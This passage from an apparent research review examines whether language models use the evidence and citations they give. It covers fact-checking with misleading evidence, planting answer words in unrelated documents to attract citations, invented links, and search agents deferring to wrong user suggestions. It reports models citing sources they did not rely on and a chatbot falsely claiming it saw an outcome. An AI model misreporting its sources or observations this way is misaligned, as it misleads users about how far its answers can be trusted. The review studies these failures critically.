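The models may be less resistant to changing their verdicts than these results suggest, because some of the "correct" evidence was weak. One false claim was that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The supplied evidence was that Romney had signed the law almost five years earlier and that it had become a blueprint for federal legislation. This didn't address the state's finances, so a model could keep its verdict without ignoring a refutation. The prompt also allowed models to use their own knowledge alongside the evidence.

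GPT-4o, by contrast, wrote the misleading evidence to support the wrong verdict, and human annotators who checked 100 examples found that 88% of them did. The margin may therefore come from comparing weak correct evidence with strong misleading evidence. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 public health claims, Llama3-8B accepted correct evidence in 74% of the cases where it had been confidently wrong, up from 31% in the original test. It accepted misleading evidence about as often as before. Low correction rates can thus be partly due to the dataset.

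Sun and colleagues also tested the models on true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, using only claims that the models had rejected from memory. When given supporting evidence, Llama3-8B still rejected just 3% of these claims, but Gemini-2.5-Flash rejected 74% and Phi-4 75%. Gemini 3 later dismissed Karpathy's genuine articles in much the same way. Llama's result does not show good judgement, because every claim in this part was true and it could have scored as well by accepting whatever it was given.

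As a partial remedy, Sun and colleagues asked each model the same question five times with the evidence and five times without it. If the evidence made the answers much less consistent, they used the verdict the model gave without it. GPT-4o-mini then averaged 61.3% across correct and misleading evidence, barely more than the 61.1% it reached by simply judging first whether the evidence was reliable. Consistency is also a doubtful sign that an answer is true, because well-written fake evidence can produce very consistent answers.

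### When evidence does change verdicts

Changing which real documents a model receives may have little effect on its verdicts. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied HerO, the baseline system in the FEVER workshop's 2025 fact-checking competition. HerO has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, then looks for real documents that resemble it. Bakke and Heggelund told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or were balanced.

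About half of the retrieved documents differed between these conditions, but the share of each verdict changed by only 0 to 4 percentage points. The largest change, with the supportive articles, moved a net 20 of the 500 claims from "refuted" to "supported". Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the model may have found the same key facts in different documents. It may also have made little use of the documents. We can't tell these explanations apart from the totals, where any verdicts that changed in opposite directions would also cancel out.

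Having documents at all made a much larger difference. From memory alone, Llama answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of the claims, compared with 2.4% for the full system. The two sets of verdicts agreed on only 31% of claims. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the documents' content from the effect of having documents to cite.

The model's views also affected the search. It refused to write at least one supportive article for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes Covid-19, but refused to write a refuting article for only two. The system was therefore better equipped to look for evidence against controversial claims than for evidence supporting them.

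The largest reported benefit from evidence comes from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 political claims. They scored the models by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each rating and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. Adding summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised scores by 233% on average. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports a best score of 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

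DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment shows that models often change their verdicts when they receive good sources, but it is weak evidence that they weighed those sources. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the answer the model had to predict. The search put the right summary among the top six results 98% of the time, so a model could score very well by finding it and copying the rating.

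To test whether a model can check a claim or only repeat its rating, researchers could remove the rating from each summary, or attach a wrong one and see whether the model follows the rating or the facts. A model that follows the rating is relying on PolitiFact's authority, which may be sensible, rather than checking the claim itself.

### Should deleting a source change the verdict?

The most obvious objection to deletion tests is that other supporting sentences may remain. This happened in Deng and colleagues' experiment, where the four off-the-shelf models had cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators marked as evidence. Some of the evidence therefore often remained after the first deletion, and keeping the verdict was appropriate if the model based it on that evidence.

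But leftover evidence can't explain the result for ordinary fine-tuning. That model cited 85% of the marked evidence, more than any off-the-shelf model, yet had the lowest sensitivity. Its accuracy also hardly changed between the first deletion and the fourth. If leftover evidence had been supporting its verdicts, accuracy should have fallen as that evidence ran out.

A deeper objection is that a true claim stays true when its source disappears. Queen is still a British band after someone deletes the sentence that says so. Deng and colleagues' test assumes that the model should judge whether the remaining sentences establish the claim, which makes "not enough information" the correct answer. But users of a fact-checking tool may well want to know whether the claim is true. In that case "supported" is still the best answer, and a model that switches to "not enough information" has become less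 useful.

The model's mistake in the Queen example was citing an irrelevant sentence. A better reply would be that the claim is true according to its training data, but that nothing in the text supports it. None of the three labels can express this.

A model that weighs evidence correctly can also fail the deletion test while passing the reversal test. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a claim before reading anything, which is odds of 19 to 1. Deleting the source leaves those odds unchanged, so the model still answers "supported" and fails the deletion test. If it instead reads a reliable source whose contents are 100 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, the odds become 19 to 100, a probability of about 16%, and the model switches to "refuted". Reversal is therefore the better test of whether a model can learn from a source, while deletion mainly shows how much of its accuracy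 comes from the evidence.

Reversing the evidence has a similar problem, because resisting false evidence can be a sign of good judgement. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes models that reported the value in a falsified passage, gave the value they remembered and objected that the source appeared to be wrong. This is more useful than either obeying the passage or ignoring it. The response did not occur in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and occurred once in a 7-billion-parameter model, but it made up a quarter of the records for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The original scoring rule discarded these answers as undetermined. A test that accepts only "supported" or "refuted" would also miss them.

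### Larger and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 and 2025, and larger models may do better. In Sun and colleagues' test, Llama3 had a margin of +0.50 with 70 billion parameters and −0.66 with 8 billion.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested newer open models on 300 real-world claims. In one condition, the model received the evidence that human annotators had collected, mixed with passages about other claims. In another, it received only the passages about other claims. This second condition avoids much of the problem of leftover evidence, because the researchers withheld everything the annotators had collected, not just the sentences the model cited.

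The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 reached a definite verdict on 203 claims with the evidence and 43 without it. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the number fell from 146 to 21. Both models usually stopped giving definite verdicts when the evidence was missing, a much better result than Llama-3.1-8B's on FEVER. However, the claims also differed, and a model is less likely to remember the subject of an obscure news story than a fact from Wikipedia.

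The two models still gave 43 and 21 verdicts, of which 27 and 17 were correct. The models may have memorized the answers, or some of the other passages may have been relevant. In a more elaborate procedure, copies of the 9-billion-parameter model proposed and audited quotations. This procedure mistakenly cited a passage about a prank website called React 365 to refute the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals.

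The larger Qwen answered "not enough information" for 59 of the 105 supported claims even when it had the evidence. One claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men, so the larger model answered "not enough information", while the smaller one accepted the claim. Some of the larger model's good performance without evidence may therefore come from a general tendency to give that answer.

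The most relevant test of 2026 frontier models uses a sales task. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen 3.8 Max, 31 contradiction cases from a benchmark about which potential customers are worth pursuing. A misleading pitch misled every model in at least 87% of the cases, and explicit reasoning did not help. A different procedure, which the paper calls grounded, recovered 81% to 90% of the cases with the same models, so they could reach the right answer. The sample is small, and judging a customer isn't the same as checking a fact. Still, this result and the finding that one invented news article can reverse most of a model's opposing forecasts suggest that a newer model may be more likely to accept a bad source than to ignore a good one.

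## Do a model's citations show what it relied on?

In Deng and colleagues' Queen example, a model cited a sentence that did not support its verdict. Models generate citations the same way they generate the rest of their text, so they can attach one to a sentence they would have written anyway. Most readers, however, take a citation as a record of where a statement came from.

### Correct and faithful citations

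*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to produce the statement. A correct citation may therefore not be faithful.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. If it took the answer from the document, the citation is faithful. If it took the answer from its training and then found a document that matched, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases.

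This does little harm in the Berlin example, because the reader can open the document and confirm the answer. It matters more when sources disagree. Suppose a model decides from memory that a drug doesn't work, then cites the only one of five trials that found no benefit. The trial supports the claim, but a reader who assumes the model weighed all five trials will trust the verdict too much.

### Planting the answer in another document

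Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy the cited words into another document. In this case, they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
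3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for the same words. It did, alongside documents 1 and 2.

The Nixon passage doesn't mention who played Apollo Creed, so the model seems to have cited it only because the words matched. The table shows how often this happened, as a percentage of the cases in which the original words reappeared in the new answer.

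| Where the researchers planted the words | Cases | Original words reappeared | Model cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A document the model had rated relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". This figure is the 273 out of 476 in the table. The researchers had altered all of these documents to attract a citation, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also leaves out the cases where the original words did not reappear. With those included, the share is 273 out of 702, or 39%.

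The 57% is also harder to interpret than the 12%, because a relevant document might be about the *Rocky* films, and adding "Carl Weathers" at the end brings it fairly close to answering the question. To check for this, the researchers gave the model only the altered document. The model produced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably didn't contain the answer, but some may have contained clues to it.

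The answers also may not have come from memory. Documents 1 and 2 were still in the prompt, so the model may have read the name there and then cited every document that contained it. Still, the result shows that a model can cite a document that contains matching words but wasn't the source of its answer.

### A reproduction with search agents

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and on three search agents that other researchers had built from it using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The agents were rewarded mainly for final answers that matched a reference answer.

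Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence and planted four words from the model's answer in a passage it had not cited. In one case, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

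They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. An altered set of documents might change a model's citations even without the planted words, so they measured both and subtracted:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The last term is zero in their main test because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same prompt would produce their original answer, which did not cite the passage. When Khan and Bhuyan instead swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, the models cited it without any planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases. This suggests that the missing control did not inflate Wallat and colleagues' 12% by much.

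The control mattered much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Qwen cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with words planted in them and 100% of the time with nothing planted, so the planted words did not raise the rate.

The table shows how often each model cited the altered passage for the planted claim in the main test.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
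|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise Qwen's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets, but the combined figure is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Like the 57%, this is the share of citations that a planted phrase could attract. Qwen's first citation for Heath Ledger may have been faithful, and a citation unaffected by the planted words may still be unfaithful.

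Rewarding correct answers did not make the agents' citations noticeably more faithful. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did three percentage points worse than Qwen. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it may have missed a small improvement. The lack of a large improvement is not surprising, because the reward did not depend on the citations.

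However, Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair but took the agents out of the setting they had trained for. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own sources.

The prompt also told the models to use only the numbered passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing a passage after the words were planted in it could therefore count as following instructions. That explanation is weak in the Heath Ledger case, where the model dropped a much better source, but nobody has checked how many of the other cases are similar.

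### How a model attaches a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that control its citations. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a similar sentence about something else. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

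Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Those activations apparently encoded that the word also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer were not among the most decisive, though we would expect them to matter most if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

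Van Dort and Heuss also gave a 20% boost to the parts of the model that promoted citations. This restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers, which suggests that partly separate processes can produce the model's answer and determine whether it cites a document.

The evidence for this separation is incomplete because it doesn't include a trace of how the model produced its answers. It also comes from only one small model, tested mostly with one document at a time. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. The model might do more than match names when several documents mention Uganda and only one gives its capital.

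### Sources the model never opened

A model can't have relied on a page that doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems gave in answers to research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work, depending on the system. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page.

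By this measure, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode. That mode runs many searches and writes a long report, with an average of 113 links per question. OpenAI's deep research system invented only 3.5% of its links, so long reports don't have to contain many invented links. All of these systems are now old.

The archive doesn't hold every page that ever existed, so some of the "invented" links may have been real. A model may also have relied on a real page but given the wrong address for it. An invented link makes the citation useless, but the sentence may still have had a source.

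Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking their own links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Having fewer dead links makes claims easier to check. But a model that replaces a dead link after writing the sentence is looking for a source to fit a claim it has already made, so the tool could make citations more correct without making them more faithful.

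A model can also cite a real source that it knows only through another document, much as human authors copy references from each other's papers. Ouilhet Olmos (2026), in *The Interface Is Downstream*, found this in Alicia, a personal AI agent with access to Ouilhet Olmos's private notes. Alicia wrote that courage requires feeling the body's fear signal instead of suppressing it, and cited a note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Alicia had never retrieved that note. It had retrieved a summary it had written earlier, which contained the claim and a citation to the note. The note itself contained only the book's details and a general remark about feeling and self-knowledge.

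A reviewer who did not know which model had produced each answer examined 33 of Alicia's citations and classed 20 as relayed in this way. The intermediary document had supplied the whole claim in 16 cases and part of it in four. The reviewer had excerpts from the credited notes for 15 of the 20, and only two of those 15 fully supported the claim. The data are private, and this was a small pilot with one reviewer and one person's notes, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is elsewhere.

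*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes similar cases in research systems that divide the work between several models. In one case, a model's research note repeated an invented claim and included the links another model had supplied for it. The final report summarised the note accurately and copied the links. A check of the report against the note found no error, because the invented claim was already in the note.

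### How often the cited page supports the sentence

Two large audits opened the cited pages and checked whether they supported the text. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. They split each answer into separate statements and had GPT-5 judge whether each listed source supported each statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that pass:

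citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

They also counted the relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported. The table shows their results for six of the systems in August 2025.

| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements with no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
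| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The columns can differ a lot because many statements had no citation. Perplexity gave only about one citation for every five statements, so most of its citations could be accurate while nearly all of its relevant statements lacked support. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5's judgements agreed only moderately with human annotators' (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks).

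*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including several from 2026. For the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 76.8%, while GPT-5.4 reached 47.7%. So a reader who glances at the linked page will usually be reassured, even when it doesn't support the sentence.

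Onweller and colleagues found that more searching made citations less reliable. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources.

Some of the failures may come from the method. When a citation appeared at the end of a passage, the researchers counted it as a citation for all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have belonged only to the last one. A model that writes longer passages between citations would score worse even if it used its sources equally well.

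### Why support cannot show which came first

An unsupported citation can't be faithful, because support is part of the definition, so these audits give only an upper limit on how many citations are faithful. If the judgements are right, at most about 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations were faithful.

*Cited but Unused* describes an attempt to measure whether models rely on the sources they cite. The method was to find a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one in every passage, and ask the model again. A model that still gave the original number must have relied on memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of claims, depending on the model. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited sources for 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as for claims that followed the passages.

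These rates depend on how the researchers edited the passages. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original date 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years away, but 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years away. A date in the wrong century is a good reason to discount a passage, so the model may have kept some of its original dates even though it took the passage into account.

*Cited but Unused* also reports that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from memory. The paper attributes this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written from memory. But in this experiment the edited passages contradicted those claims, so a checker that compared the dates should have detected the mismatch. The result mostly shows that these checkers were poor at detecting a changed number.

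In ordinary use, where nobody has edited the cited page, checking that the page supports a sentence can't show whether the model relied on it. The model might read on the page that Berlin is the capital of Germany and repeat it, or it might remember the fact and then find the page. The page supports the sentence in both cases, so even a perfect checker would give the same result. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two explanations should not change our view of which is true.

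Records of when a model opened each page can sometimes show that it wrote a sentence before opening the page it cites. Otherwise, someone has to change the sources and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes each source in turn and scores the effect separately from whether the answer is right and whether the citations match the expected documents. As in Deng and colleagues' test, though, the answer may stay the same because it has other support, so replacing a fact in the source with a false one is more informative.

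Qwen2.5-7B could answer 220 of the questions in *Cited but Unused* without any passages. When given the edited passages, it followed them on 191 of those questions. So a model may rely on the passages it is given even when it could have answered from memory.

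## Do search agents look for evidence or for confirmation?

Most of the fact-checking and citation experiments gave the model its evidence, but a search agent has to find its own and may answer without searching.

### Answering without searching

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, analysed about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. The logs recorded no page visits for 34% of answers from Google's Gemini models, 24% from OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 2% from Perplexity's Sonar models. The logs were probably incomplete, since 7% of the links GPT-4o cited did not appear in them. Some of the questions also may not have needed a search.

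CJR's evidence that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches consists of two answers, one to Wired and one to the Tow Center. These can show that the decision to search varies, but not how often that decision is wrong.

Newer models differ even more. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3 searched the web on 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Some of this difference comes from the developers' instructions. When the researchers gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, a leaked version of GPT-5.3's search instructions, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. That was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3, so the model itself also matters a lot.

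Searching more often did not guarantee better answers. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3 chose to search, its factuality score was 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 without. Claude scored slightly worse with search (3.29) than without it (3.41). All four models scored highest on the prompts for which they chose not to search, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search. But those prompts may just have been easier. Testing this would require making the models search on those prompts too.

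A model's decision whether to search is easier to judge when it can't answer from memory. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), since updated with tests from August 2026, used 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. Four OpenAI and Anthropic models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of them, and were always wrong when they didn't. Models therefore usually notice that they need current information when the need is fairly obvious, as it was in Kale's questions, which had cues such as "currently". A claim sent to a fact-checker may lack such cues.

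### Searching without opening a page

A model can also search and answer from the snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under each result. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of the GPT-5.6 models, on facts that had changed after its training cutoff. Luna searched every time but opened a page in only 46.4% of cases. In August 2026, they asked it whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna answered yes, citing PayPal's own website, after running one search and opening none of the 18 results.

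Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open model set-ups the same search results. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the models, because the weakest one also opened the fewest pages. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Gemma-4-31b accepted an outdated claim about an athlete's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the athlete's Wikipedia page itself, and in none when the page was already in the prompt. It opened no pages in any of the 14 failures.

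Outdated answers can come from search results as well as memory. For 33 of 47 sports facts, at least one snippet named the athlete's former club. Another model, qwen3-8b, accepted 1 of 50 outdated claims when it had no evidence but 16 of 49 when it could search, probably because its search results misled it. Overall, though, search raised accuracy on claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model.

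### Three tests of what agents search for

A search agent may follow leads from the pages it finds, or it may guess the answer first and then look for a page that confirms it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes three tests designed to distinguish these behaviors. The tests use BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that are supposed to require long web searches, and a version of it with a fixed library of documents. The scores below are the percentage of questions a model got right in at least one of four attempts.

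In the first test, the models had no tools. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search, they reached about 73% and 70%. DeepSeek gained far more from searching, although the final scores were nearly the same.

For the second test, the researchers removed from the library every document that supported the right answer. They left irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the answer. The search tool still worked normally.

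| Model | No tools | Search without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tools at all.

The third test traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries contained something that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agents used its evidence in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

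*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use the web mainly to confirm what they already believe. The third test supports part of this, because agents often searched for their own guesses. But the second test shows that they don't always keep those guesses. An agent that repeated its original answer whatever it found would have scored about 26% with the supporting documents removed, the same as with no tools. Scores instead collapsed because searching changed the agents' answers, in this case for the worse.

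Abandoning a guess may even have been reasonable. Suppose an agent's guess has a 40% chance of being right. Suppose also that a search would find support for a right guess 90% of the time and appear to support a wrong one 5% of the time. If the search finds no support, the chance that the guess is right becomes

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

The agents had no reason to suspect that someone had removed the documents, so an unsuccessful search was evidence against their guesses. If only right answers count, a guess with a 7% chance of being right is still better than no answer. But an agent that says it found nothing is more useful to a reader than one that adopts an answer from a misleading document, and the scoring counts both as equally wrong.

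Searching for a guess isn't necessarily a fault either. BrowseComp questions describe something without naming it, so an agent often has to think of a candidate before it can search for anything specific. Everyday questions usually name their subject. In the real conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, few search terms came from the model's own knowledge, although their share also rose as the search went on.

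The low rate of evidence use is harder to excuse, but it may partly depend on the task. Kale examined cases where a model searched but still answered a simple factual question wrongly. The model had found the right information and failed to use it in no more than 17% of these cases. Bad queries and poor sources caused most of the errors. In BrowseComp's long searches, a useful document may supply only one clue among many, and an agent that returns to it after four rounds counts as not having used it.

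### Questions that memory can't answer

The researchers built a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, to remove the advantage of memory. Its 335 questions depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days, such as minor software vulnerabilities. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, they averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.1% to 43.2%. DeepSeek v3.2, which had the lowest score on BrowseComp, fell only from 51.4% to 37.6% and overtook several other models.

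Harder questions probably don't explain the drop. A separate group of people, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The models' knowledge must therefore have contributed a lot to their BrowseComp scores, but it could have done so by helping them search. Someone who knows a field well will find a paper in it faster, and won't necessarily misjudge the paper.

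### Planting a wrong answer

Researchers can test whether an early belief distorts a search by supplying the belief themselves. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built collections of 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events, so that models could not know the answers from training. An agent could search a collection and open documents, in at most eight actions. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table compares these runs with runs on the same questions without a suggestion. "Counter-evidence" means documents that support the right answer, and negative numbers mean the rate rose.

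| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in how often search results included counter-evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

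When a user suggested a wrong answer, the two GPT-5.6 models often failed to find the counter-evidence. This is the clearest case of agents looking for confirmation, or at least not looking for anything else. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku found the counter-evidence as often as they did without the suggestion, so their extra errors came later, when they chose what to open or what to conclude. The three larger Claude models were essentially unaffected, so not every search agent seeks confirmation. Because the wrong answer came from the user, the affected models may have been deferring to a person more than defending a belief.

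The order of search results had a similar effect. Xiao and Yu showed agents the same three results, with either the document supporting the wrong answer or the one supporting the right answer listed first. In nine models, listing the document that supported the wrong answer first raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points. When they instead put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models. Agents in the search version could take only three actions, so they couldn't check much, but an agent working under tight limits in real use would face the same problem.

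Opening the right document was enough to keep some models from giving the wrong answer. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it saw the wrong document first but then opened the right one. In the 142 runs where it didn't open the right one, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax still gave the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the right document.

Another way to study confirmation is to let a model choose its own tests. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear that it fits, although the real rule is any increasing sequence. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven model set-ups a similar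 task with various rules. All of them mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, with between 0.14 and 0.72 contradicting triples for every fitting one.

Models that tried more tests contradicting their current guess tended to discover the rule more often. But switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A test that fits the guess can also refute it if the real rule is narrower, so the ratio only roughly measures how open a model is to being wrong.

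### Agents that ignore experimental results

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* opens with a YouTuber who asked several chatbots what happens when you hold a pen in both hands and let go of one end. The chatbots predicted that the free end would swing down. The YouTuber then let go of one end on live video and held the pen level with one hand, but ChatGPT replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected."

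The article's main evidence is a much larger study. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out the structure of a molecule. According to Science News, the researchers labelled each step the agent took in 619 of the tasks. In 68% of these, the agent at least once collected a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without testing it. It revised a belief in response to contradicting evidence in only 26%.

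The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and it had nothing to revise. Science News describes the figure as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence, but that rate would exclude those traces. A trace counts toward the 68% if the agent left even one result unused, and many of the unused results may not have mattered. This rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks where the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure, and lowest, at 60%, in those where it had to form and test hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, labeled the traces, and it could label only what the agents wrote down.

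A stronger test is to change the experimental data and see whether the conclusion changes too, much as the fact-checking experiments did with written evidence. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. Agents received the original data, data without the evidence for the right answer, or data edited to support a different answer. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 averaged 95% accuracy with the original data, but 83% with only the question and some background. When the data supported a different answer, they gave that answer in 61% of runs and the original answer in 30%.

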